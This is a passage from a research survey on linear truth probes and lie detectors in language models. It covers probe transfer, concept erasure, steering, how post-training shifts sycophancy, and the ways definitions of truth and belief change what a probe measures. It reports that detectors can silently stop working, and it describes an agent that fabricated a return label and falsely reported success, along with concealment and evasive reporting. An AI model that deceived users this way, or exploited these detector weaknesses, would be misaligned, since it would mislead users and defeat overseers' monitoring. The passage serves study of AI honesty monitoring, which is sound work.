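Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

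Three of the four researchers later explained why the line is so straight. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, consider a test set in which half the statements are true and the scores of each class follow a bell curve. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each class. Then:

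AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

The approximation holds when the test domain's own probe separates the classes very well. Both quantities level off at similar rates as s grows.

| Gap s | AUROC | Mahalanobis similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Over this range, the AUROC is roughly 0.5 plus 0.58 times the similarity, so the expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of 0.28 would correspond to a similarity of about −0.38.

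Ying and colleagues confirmed the relationship in three models, at several layers of the largest, and on 24 datasets, including some for tasks unrelated to truth, such as guessing a writer's gender. R² was at least 0.93 in all of these tests, while for ordinary cosine it fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker, with an R² of 0.79, for probes that subtract the average false activations from the average true ones, as Marks and Tegmark's did.

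The relationship is therefore mostly a fact about linear probes rather than about truth. It corrects a misleading measurement, but it doesn't explain why a model represents sycophancy and geography along different directions. Overseers also can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on claims that nobody can check, because calculating the similarity requires training a probe on labelled examples from the new domain.

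*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) studied directions that separate right answers from wrong ones on school science questions, biology exams and questions that invite misconceptions. In two small models, the ordinary cosines between these directions were all between −0.15 and 0.15, and the researchers concluded that models keep distinct notions of correctness in independent parts of their activation space. Yet the school science direction also worked on related exam subjects, where it beat the models' own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points, though it failed on the misconception questions. The cosines were low in both cases, so they gave little indication of which transfer would succeed, and this weakens arguments that rely on ordinary angles.

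### Removing general directions to find specific ones

Training on many domains favours directions that work for all of them. Finding a direction that works for only one domain is harder, because a probe trained on that domain will also use any general signal available. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* deals with this by finding the general directions and removing them. The method builds on iterative nullspace projection:

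1. Train a probe on all the domains, and scale its weights to length 1. Call the resulting direction v.
2. Remove v from every list of activations h by replacing h with h − (v·h)v.
3. Train a new probe on what remains. Its direction is at right angles to v.
4. Repeat until there are several general directions.
5. Remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
6. Train probes on one domain at a time, using only what is left.

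For example, let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the method subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero. Once this is true for every statement, no later probe can use that direction.

The first general direction classified 85% of logical statements correctly and did better on other domains. The next four, all at right angles to it and to one another, also worked across the domains. Two probes can therefore be at right angles even though both separate true from false on every subject in the study, which is another reason not to count truth signals by measuring angles.

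After removing the general and group directions, the researchers could still find directions that accurately classified statements from one domain. Most of these performed close to chance on other domains. A model's activations therefore contain information that distinguishes true from false statements in one dataset but not in others. This information may not be about truth, though. Once the general signal is gone, a probe will use whatever still separates the two classes, which could include quirks in how Gemini wrote false statements about fiction or logic. The researchers acknowledge that machine-written statements may contain such quirks.

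### Erasing one kind of truth

In another experiment, the researchers looked for directions that several domains share. They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can recover a chosen distinction. They erased the difference between true and false for one kind of statement, such as definitional truths, and applied the same change to the activations for all the other kinds. They then retrained every probe and repeated the transfer tests.

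Different arrangements of truth directions should produce different results.

| If the model had only … | … then erasing definitional truth should |
| --- | --- |
| One direction shared by every domain | Make true and false inseparable in every domain |
| A separate direction for each domain | Affect definitional statements alone |
| Directions shared by various groups of domains | Leave other domains separable but disrupt some transfers between them |

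The results matched the bottom row. Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, while probes for the other domains still worked perfectly on statements from their own domains. But some of those probes no longer worked on other domains where they had succeeded before, even though the researchers hadn't erased truth in either domain. Which transfers failed depended on which kind of truth had been erased.

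Suppose empirical, fictional and definitional truths share a direction. Erasing definitional truth removes that direction. A probe trained on empirical statements can still find other signals in them, but these may not extend to fiction.

The researchers also estimated how large the shared parts were. They assumed that each possible group of domains might have its own set of directions, and looked for the simplest combination that would reproduce all the transfer scores. The best fit gave most weight to groups of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truths together, and less to directions shared by every domain or confined to one. This estimate is inferred from the pattern of scores and assumes that transfer is a sum of the directions two domains share. The erasure results are stronger evidence, because neither a single common direction nor a set of unrelated ones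 would produce them.

### Steering along general and specific directions

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. To find out which directions affect answers, the researchers added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 15, and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as the name of a different person, and calculated:

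log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A direction that makes the model favour the truth should raise this number. The 14 domain-specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the first change multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by about 1.05 and the second multiplies it by about 0.93.

The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. In the most confident tenth of cases, the average change was about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so it didn't correct the model's mistakes. The specific directions that helped did so mainly by making wrong answers less probable. The general direction made both answers more probable, but raised the probability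 of the wrong one more.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The test used factual questions, which suit directions learned from facts, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the score even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, the probe might form the general direction by mixing specific ones, and only the specific ones might influence the model's output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

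Jayabahu also found that the best direction for reading the truth wasn't the best for changing behaviour. The probe that identified the secret bit perfectly had almost no effect when used to steer the trained model, making at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In another version, Gemma was prompted to lie. When the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% under steering with this probe, and from 16% to 93% with the less accurate probe, which was trained only on conversations with allies.

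Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief require the model to use a representation, so this counts against treating a general direction as the model's own representation of truth. But the steering results on factual questions are too small to settle the matter, and come from one layer of one model. Marks and Tegmark's direction for cities had a large effect on the model's true-or-false answers about Spanish translations, so a direction shared by at least two subjects can influence a model's output.

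A lie detector might work even if the model doesn't use the direction the detector reads. But further training could then change that direction without making the model's answers any worse, so nobody would notice that the detector had stopped working.

### How chat training moved sycophancy

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a helpful chatbot. The researchers compared models before and after this second stage, called post-training. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested the probes on sycophantic lies.

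| Model | AUROC before post-training | AUROC after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions for sycophancy and the other kinds of truth also became less similar after post-training. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

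Chat models are known to be more sycophantic than their base models, and the researchers suggest that this change in geometry may help explain why. The comparison can't establish that, because post-training changes many things at once. It could have changed how the model represents its lies. It could also have made the model more willing to accept an expert's opinion, in which case some of the supposed lies would have become sincere.

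Whatever the cause, later training can change a model's truth directions even when the subject matter and pretraining text stay the same. A probe that partly detected sycophancy in one version of a model may therefore no longer detect it after training that made the model more eager to please.

### What a probe trained on everything can establish

The probe trained on all the datasets separates true from false, or honest from dishonest, in every one of them, so a single linear boundary can cover all these domains. But the researchers trained it on labelled examples of every kind of statement they tested it on, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new kind.

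Separate axes could also produce this result, as the earlier example of a summed probe showed. A general direction might be a sum of domain-specific signals, or it might be a shared signal that each domain contributes to, as different properties fill the truth role in Lynch's theory. Either kind of direction would work on the training domains.

The evidence for something shared is stronger for the five kinds of truth, because probes trained on one kind worked on the others. There is no such evidence for sycophancy or the expectation-inverted set, and the combined probe may have worked on those two only because its training included them.

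In Jayabahu's experiments, training on conversations with both allies and rivals solved one generalisation problem but not another. The training prompts stated a secret bit, which the resulting direction read perfectly. Jayabahu then tested the same direction, without retraining, on prompts from which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on these prompts reached 1.000.

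These results are compatible with those of Azizian and colleagues, who concluded in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* that models have "multiple geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. The two studies tested different datasets but got similar results when they used similar training data.

| Test | Azizian and colleagues | *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* |
| --- | --- | --- |
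| Leave the target out of training | Much worse than the target's own probe | Near chance on sycophancy, but good among the five kinds of truth |
| Include the target in training | Slightly worse than the target's own probe | About as good as the best single probe |
| Predict transfer from ordinary cosine | R² = 0.35 | R² = 0.56 |

Azizian and colleagues found that no mixture of the other tasks' directions matched the target task's own probe. The spectrum hypothesis also predicts this result, since the target's probe can use task-specific directions that the other tasks' probes lack.

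The studies differ most in how well their probes transferred between ordinary subjects. Azizian and colleagues tested the correctness of models' own answers, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used mostly simple statements that the model could easily judge. Its model was also about ten times larger, and its probes read a middle layer instead of a late one. Any of these differences might explain why its probes transferred better.

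The spectrum hypothesis is easier to support than to refute. It allows for general, specific and intermediate directions, so almost any mixture of successful and failed transfers fits it. It becomes more useful when it specifies which domains share directions, and the erasure experiments begin to identify them. Based on the hypothesis, the researchers recommend training detectors on data that is as diverse as possible and not assuming that they will catch a new kind of deception.

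### What a truth direction is made of

A general direction might be a mixture. In July 2026, Vicidomini tried to separate one into its components, using 14 small models from six families. His truth direction is the one along which the activations for paired true and false sentences differ most. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet."

He measured how much this direction missed by comparing it with a full linear probe. For one of the models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the gap depended on the material.

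| Material | AUROC of the direction | AUROC of the probe | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| More obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Facts mixed with misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini interprets the gap as a measure of how many dimensions truth occupies. But the full probe also uses only one direction, so the gap may just mean that the direction of greatest difference isn't the best one for separating true from false.

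Vicidomini then traced where the signal comes from. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the layer where truth was easiest to read, the attention part's contribution separated true from false better than the feed-forward part's in all 14 models. In later layers, the feed-forward parts tended to weaken the signal. When he switched them off in three of these layers in TinyLlama, the AUROC rose from 0.574 to 0.785. It also rose in the other eight models he tested this way.

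A more precise test removed only what the feed-forward parts wrote along the truth direction. This improved the AUROC in 17 of 18 cases, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But the average improvement was only 0.014, so most of the weakening must have another cause. Vicidomini suggests that after the middle layers, a model shifts from representing the fact to predicting the next word.

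The part of the study most relevant to fragmentation compares truth directions for 33 relations, including people's native languages, products' manufacturers and places' continents. Vicidomini found a separate direction for each relation and recorded, for each model, which directions were close together and which were far apart. These patterns correlated positively in all 91 pairs of models, with an average correlation of 0.798 after he corrected for measurement error.

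Different models arrange their truth directions in similar ways. If each direction were an accident of training, we wouldn't expect the directions for languages and continents to be related in the same way in Llama and Qwen. The pattern was absent from the models' input layer, which suggests that it doesn't come just from the words in the sentences. But all the models were tested on the same dataset and probably learned from much of the same text, so the similarity doesn't show that the arrangement reflects the nature of truth.

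The pattern of relations between the specific directions was also more stable than the directions themselves. Removing the final full stop from each sentence rotated the overall truth direction by more than 60 degrees, but the pattern stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.775.

An earlier version of the analysis used only eight relations. In Qwen, the direction computed from all of them together was almost identical to the one for continents, with a cosine of 0.99, because continents contributed the largest and most consistent differences. The continent direction also pointed the opposite way from those for languages. Combining data from many subjects therefore doesn't guarantee that the result reflects every subject, and researchers need to check the performance on each one.

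All of Vicidomini's models have fewer than four billion parameters, and the 33 relations cover only facts that a model can recall. He predicts that a truth direction for arithmetic, where a model has to calculate the answer, would fit the same arrangement but less closely than the others. He proposes testing this with pairs such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 − 2 = 4", which differ only in the operation. If the arithmetic direction were at right angles to all the others, the shared arrangement would be a feature of stored facts and not of truth in general.

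## Experiments that change what counts as true

Before researchers can train a probe, they must decide which statements to label as true. Nobody disputes the label for "Paris is in France", but a statement about a fictional character could reasonably get more than one label. A model's own answers raise a similar problem, because the model may accept a wrong answer. Several studies have changed the labels while keeping the model the same, to see how much a probe's results depend on its designer's choices.

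### Is "Frodo carried the Ring" true?

"Frodo carries the Ring" is true in the story of *The Lord of the Rings*. But Frodo never existed, so we could call the sentence false, or neither true nor false because the name refers to nobody. Researchers have classified such sentences differently. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, for example, counts "Peter Pan can fly" as true.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a model has two activations. One records whether a statement fits the real world, and is zero for fiction. The other records whether the statement matches what the model has read, in an atlas or a novel.

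| Statement | Fits the real world | Matches what the model has read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 |
| Frodo carried the Ring | 0 | 1 |
| Frodo sold the Ring | 0 | −1 |

We look for the linear probe that leaves the widest gap between true and false statements. Its weights depend on how we label fiction.

| Label for fiction | Weights of the best probe |
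| --- | --- |
| True if it happens in the story | (0, 1) |
| Always false | (1, 0) |
| Neither, so left out of training | (1, 1) |

The probe that labels truths in fiction as true is at right angles to the one that labels all fiction as not true. Both probes were applied to the same model and differ only in their definition of truth, so the angle between them does not by itself show that the model represents truth in two ways. We therefore can't say whether a model has one truth direction until we have specified which statements count as true.

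Leaving fiction out of the probe's training data doesn't avoid the problem. With weights of (1, 1) and a threshold of zero, "Frodo carried the Ring" scores 1, so the probe classes it as true even though nobody decided it should count as true.

### A probe with three answers

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that can also answer "neither". They define the three categories by what a model has learned, not by the facts:

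- A statement is true for the model if what it learned in training supports the statement strongly enough.
- It is false for the model if what it learned supports the negation strongly enough.
- It is neither if what it learned supports neither of them strongly enough.

"The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false according to any map, but it is neither true nor false for a model whose training data never mentions Bissau. A probe trained on true-or-false labels taken from maps has no category for such a statement.

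Researchers rarely know exactly what text a model was trained on, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented names that could not have appeared in it, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They mixed sentences like this with true and false ones about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Their method trains three linear probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or "neither") from the other two, and converts their scores into probabilities. Training uses every token, because a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at "Latvia". The method beat a simpler three-way probe, trained only on the last token, in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers also adapted ordinary two-way probes to answer "neither" when their confidence was low, but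 these probes often classed the invented statements as true or false with high confidence.

The directions for "true" and "false" were much less opposed than they would be if falsehood were just the opposite of truth, in which case their cosine similarity would be −1. Their effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the pair covers, averaged 1.93 on a scale from 1 (a single line) to 2. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that "neither" has its own signal.

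The evidence for asymmetry is weaker than it looks, because each probe also had to reject the "neither" statements. Suppose true statements are at +1 on a truth axis, false statements at −1, and "neither" statements at 0. Suppose also that true and false statements are at +1 on a familiarity axis, while the "neither" statements, which are invented, are at −1. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each group's average gives a direction of (1.5, 1) for "true" and (−1.5, 1) for "false". Their cosine similarity is only −0.38, even though true and false statements are exact opposites on the truth axis. The probe result therefore rules out an arrangement with all three groups along one line, but not a single direction that separates true from false among familiar statements.

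The third signal could also be a sign of unfamiliar words. A model might react to "Staakess" the same way in a question or a shopping list. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether invented names are a good substitute for facts a model happens not to know.

Steering gives some evidence that the models use these directions. Just before the word that completes each statement, the researchers pushed the activations along a truth direction and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random one. On a standardised scale, the difference was 0.44 for their direction, 0.41 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' method and 0.16 for a simple difference between averages. Allowing for a third category therefore improved classification more clearly than control over the model.

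### Relabelling fictional and invented statements

Frodo doesn't exist, but a language model has probably read a great deal about him. A team that includes Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used this difference to separate being unreal from being unfamiliar. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added fictional statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" to the invented ones. They tested 21 models in three steps:

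1. Train a probe to accept only real-world truths and to reject everything else, including fiction.
2. Relabel a group of fictional or invented statements as true, and train the probe again.
3. Test both probes on real-world truths left out of training, and count how many of those that the original probe accepted the new one rejects.

The new probes rejected fewer than 2% of the accepted truths about cities, 4% of those about medicines and 8% of those about word meanings. Relabelling invented statements often caused at least as many changes as relabelling fictional ones. An earlier version of the paper put the share of changed verdicts at up to 40% for word meanings, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

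Even a very low rate wouldn't mean that the truth direction hadn't changed. In the Frodo example, relabelling fiction turns the direction by 90 degrees, yet "Paris is in France" counts as true before and after. The test measures whether verdicts on ordinary facts stay the same when the definition of truth changes. Knowing that they do would reassure overseers, but researchers can't use the result to count truth directions.

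Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They put 100 statements from one group before a true statement, then asked the models whether that last statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of true statements that models had previously accepted but no longer called true.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word meanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 49% |
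| Invented, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The models abandoned true answers more often after reading about places and words they had never seen. But this may not mean they stopped believing the facts. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might reasonably interpret the question as being about an invented world too. An answer of "neither" also counted as abandoning the true answer.

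The facts that models stopped treating as true tended to be obscure or ambiguous. In 15 of the 21 models, they included some involving rare words such as "ptomaine", and in 10 they included some involving names with several meanings, such as Lima, a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru. A change of definition may therefore mostly affect facts that a model was already uncertain about.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

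A sentence can lack a truth value even when every word is familiar and all the facts are known. If three out of five patients improved, "The patients improved" isn't true, because two of them did not. But "The patients didn't improve" isn't true either. Linguists describe such sentences with a rule that has three outcomes:

- "The patients improved" is true if every patient improved.
- It is false if no patient improved.
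- Otherwise it is neither.

"All the patients improved" works differently. It is simply false if even one patient did not improve.

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow this rule. They wrote 100 scenarios about groups of people or things and asked seven models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, to judge sentences about the groups. The models were nearly always right when the whole group was alike or when the sentence contained "all". But for mixed groups, no model answered "neither" to both the sentence and its negation in more than 15% of scenarios, and the average was 5%. The models called the negated sentence false 84% of the time.

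The models' explanations suggest that they correctly judged the positive sentence not true, then treated "not true" as "false". When they reasoned step by step and called that sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it with a word such as "all" or "every". Telling the models the rule helped one of them, Yi-1.5, raising the share of gaps it identified from 1% to 56%. It made Llama 3.1 worse, raising the share of scenarios in which the model called both sentences false from 54% to 99%.

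These gaps cause problems for methods that assume a statement or its negation must be true. Burns and colleagues trained their probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. A probe that correctly gave both sentences about the patients a probability of 0.1 would have a loss of 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 for a probe that always assigns 0.5. Their method would therefore push the probe to classify one of the sentences as true.

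Nakshbandi and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so the activations might still distinguish "neither" from "false". Sentences like these would test a three-way probe better than invented cities, because the probe couldn't succeed by detecting strange words. They also resemble claims overseers care about. A model that reports "The patients improved" after a mixed trial has left out something a doctor would want to know, even though it hasn't stated a plain falsehood.

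### Momentary belief and stored knowledge

To find out whether a probe tracks truth or belief, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected errors that models could recognise when asked separately. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", although it can correctly say where she was born when asked. Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back. The three main models they tested, with seven or eight billion parameters, took back between 1.5% and 26% of these errors.

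The researchers trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated questions, then applied them to the models' own answers. The probes did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones but were much better at predicting which answers a model would take back. A model tended to withdraw answers that the probe scored as false and stand by those scored as true.

Steering suggests that this link is causal. Pushing the activations at the end of an answer towards "false" made the models withdraw more than 70% of their answers, while pushing them towards "true" reduced withdrawals almost to zero. Steering also affected whether a model went on to check its answer. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama 3.1 8B stopped straight after the answer 74% of the time without steering. Pushing towards "false" reduced this to 0.2%, and pushing towards "true" raised it to 99%.

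Yang and Jia interpret the probe's score as the model's momentary belief, which can differ from its stored knowledge. The steering results support a connection between the probe's direction and what the model does next, which most truth probes have not shown. But steering towards "false" made models withdraw correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the direction might represent willingness to stand by an answer, whatever the reason.

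Whether an answer counts as honest depends on how belief is defined. "Hillary Clinton" is an honest mistake if belief means the model's state as it answers. But if belief means the answer the model would give when asked directly where she was born, "Hillary Clinton" contradicts its belief, although nothing suggests an intention to deceive. A lie detector using one definition could pass a statement that a detector using the other would flag.

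### When correctness and self-judgement disagree

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) compared whether a model's answers were correct with whether the model believed they were. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, attempting each one eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then asked the model whether it believed each chosen answer was correct, counting only confident judgements.

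| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Most probes learn mainly from groups A and D, where correctness and self-judgement agree. Groups B and C, where the two disagree, can show which one a probe tracks. A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu first trained a probe to detect correct answers by subtracting the average activations of all wrong answers from those of all correct ones, without using the self-judgements. When tested on the other subject, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model accepted (C) higher than correct answers that it rejected (B). This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87.

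Lu then calculated a separate direction for each property. Writing A, B, C and D for the average activations of the four groups:

self-judgement direction = [(A − B) + (C − D)]/2

correctness direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2

Each formula compares answers that differ in one property but not the other. The two directions add up to A − D, so a probe trained only on groups A and D mixes them.

The next table shows how well each direction ranked the disputed answers, B and C, on material not used to find it.

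| Test | Self-judgement direction, ranking accepted answers higher | Correctness direction, ranking correct answers higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From mathematics to films, or the reverse | AUROC 0.57–0.93 | AUROC 0.17–0.44 |
| From either subject to multiple-choice exams or common misconceptions | AUROC 0.54–0.82 | AUROC 0.21–0.49 |

The model rejected the disputed answers that were correct and accepted those that were wrong, so ranking these answers by self-judgement exactly reverses their ranking by correctness. An AUROC of 0.17 for correctness is therefore an AUROC of 0.83 for self-judgement. Even the direction Lu calculated for correctness mostly tracked the model's self-judgement when applied to a new subject.

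One possible reason is that models accept some answers more firmly than others. If a model is surer of the correct answers it accepts than of the wrong ones, subtracting C from A will still capture that difference in confidence. This would also explain why the correctness direction did badly within a single subject, scoring below 0.5 in seven of eight tests. A model can assess its answer only from the information it has, so we shouldn't expect its activations to reveal much about correctness beyond that.

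These results may explain some of the fragmentation. Azizian and colleagues labelled answers by correctness, but a model's confidence may match correctness closely in trivia and poorly in mathematics. Probes trained on the two tasks could then differ even if the model used the same signal for confidence in both. Labelling answers by the model's own judgement might reveal a more general direction. However, Lu didn't compare the two labelling methods on ordinary answers, and some of the transfers were weak.

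Self-judgement is also different from belief. Lu measured it by asking the model, which could hide an error by saying that it believed its answer. A probe trained on these replies might learn to predict what the model will endorse, and Lu accepts that the signal may reflect endorsement or commitment rather than an assessment of correctness.

### Premises that shift a probe's verdict

The words before a sentence can also change whether it counts as true. "The children are wet" is neither clearly true nor clearly false by itself, but it becomes very likely after "Four children are playing in some water."

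In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to such premises in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Some examples described pictures, and others came from school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest day. Each premise came with a note saying it was correct or incorrect. The following averages come from one probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on science answers without premises.

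| What came before the answer | Average probability that a supported answer was true |
| --- | --- |
| No premise | 0.50 |
| Supporting premise, marked "correct" | 0.78 |
| Supporting premise, marked "incorrect" | 0.59 |

A model could accept the note, so that denying a supporting premise removes a reason to accept the answer, or it could ignore the note and rely on its own view of the premise. These premises were mostly ordinary facts, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, so a model that ignored the note would still rate the answer as more likely. The figure of 0.59 suggests a mixture of both.

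Training may change how much weight a model gives to whether the text calls a premise correct. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions gave this more weight than the version without that training. If that model repeats a user's false claim and then draws a conclusion from it, a probe might score the conclusion as true because it follows from the claim. Overseers could mistake the score for evidence that the model believes the conclusion.

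Irrelevant text also affected the probes' scores. For probes trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence often moved the score about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error for the science questions.

But the directions picked up more than noise. In Llama 2 13B, the researchers moved the activations for a premise towards "false" and measured the answer along the same direction. The probability of answers that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of answers it contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it reasons from one sentence to another, which is one thing we expect a belief to do.

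### Whether belief has one format

A lie detector has to measure what a model believes, so truth probes are better suited to the job if they track the model's judgement rather than the facts. But a general honesty signal then depends on whether the model represents its beliefs in a single format, and a theory of truth alone can't settle whether it does.

Research on conversations gives reasons to doubt that there is a single format. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, compared four measures of a model's confidence in its answers to trivia questions:

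- The confidence that the model stated.
- The probability it gave to the words of its answer.
- The score of a linear probe trained on its first answers and then left unchanged.
- The probability it gave to "true" when asked to assess its answer.

After each answer, a simulated user asked again, insisted on a wrong answer, or supplied the right one. The table shows the average change for Qwen 2.5 7B over 200 questions.

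| User's next message | Stated confidence | Probability of the words | Probe | Probability of "true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Insists on a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Supplies the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. Tran concludes that the probe follows whichever answer the model settles on. On questions left out of the probe's training, this pattern held for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B but not for four other models. The analysis was exploratory because Tran's preregistered hypotheses had failed.

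Tran argues that measures which respond so differently can't all estimate one underlying confidence. They might still be imperfect signs of it. Stated confidence barely identified correct first answers (AUROC 0.56), while the other three measures scored about 0.85. After the user insisted on a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65, but that of the probability of "true" stayed at 0.86, so the model could still assess its answer fairly well when asked.

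Deciding what to call belief is harder when a model adopts a point of view. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for what people of a past era believed is nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. It also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) avoids part of the problem by defining a model's default belief as what its usual assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie.

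A model's momentary judgement, its answer to a direct question and its default belief can all differ. Overseers therefore have to choose which one an honest statement must match before they can test whether a single probe detects that one on every subject.

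## Tests of lie detectors on different kinds of lie

Overseers might need more than one lie detector even if they settle which of a model's beliefs an honest statement must match, and even if the model stores all those beliefs in one format. A truth probe measures whether a model accepts a sentence, whereas a lie occurs when the model asserts a sentence it rejects, for some purpose, to some audience and in some situation. The purpose, audience and situation can all affect the activations, and a probe trained on examples of lying may rely on any of them.

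### What a lie adds to a falsehood

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications. In one task, a user wanted to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own "return label" text file, emailed it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label.

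Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's report can mislead:

- Falsification: the agent makes an explicit claim that the record of its actions contradicts.
- Concealment: the agent leaves out an important fact it knew, in a report that seems complete.
- Equivocation: the agent uses evasive wording about a problem it had noticed.

Only falsification requires a false statement. An agent that lists nineteen successful refunds and omits a twentieth that failed may believe every statement in its report. If honesty means saying only what one believes, the agent was honest even though it misled the user, and a truth probe applied to its sentences would have no falsehood to detect.

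Lies also differ in purpose and audience. A patient who feels ill might tell a doctor "I feel fine" to get out of hospital, and tell a friend the same thing to spare her worry. A single concept of truth explains why both statements are false, but it doesn't imply that the two lies look alike inside the speaker's head or inside a model.

Researchers can therefore look for the conflict between assertion and belief, which every lie involves, or for the intention to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying by the conflict and notes that everyday usage normally requires the intention as well. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also sets intention aside and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. On this definition, a knowing falsehood can happen to be true, like Ibbieta's statement about the cemetery.

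### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the other route and trained probes to detect an intention to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Tell a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and insert a factual statement as its reply.
2. Insert the same statement after telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.
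3. Record the activations for each reply, except those for its last five tokens. The recording might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the statement has become true or false.
4. Train a linear probe to tell which instruction the model received.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can't succeed by checking facts. It has to use whatever the instruction changed.

These probes also worked on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 according to Jayabahu. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. Other researchers found that these probes often flagged fiction and role-play, which suggests the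 probes detected something broader than deception.

### Two thousand probes and sixteen kinds of deception

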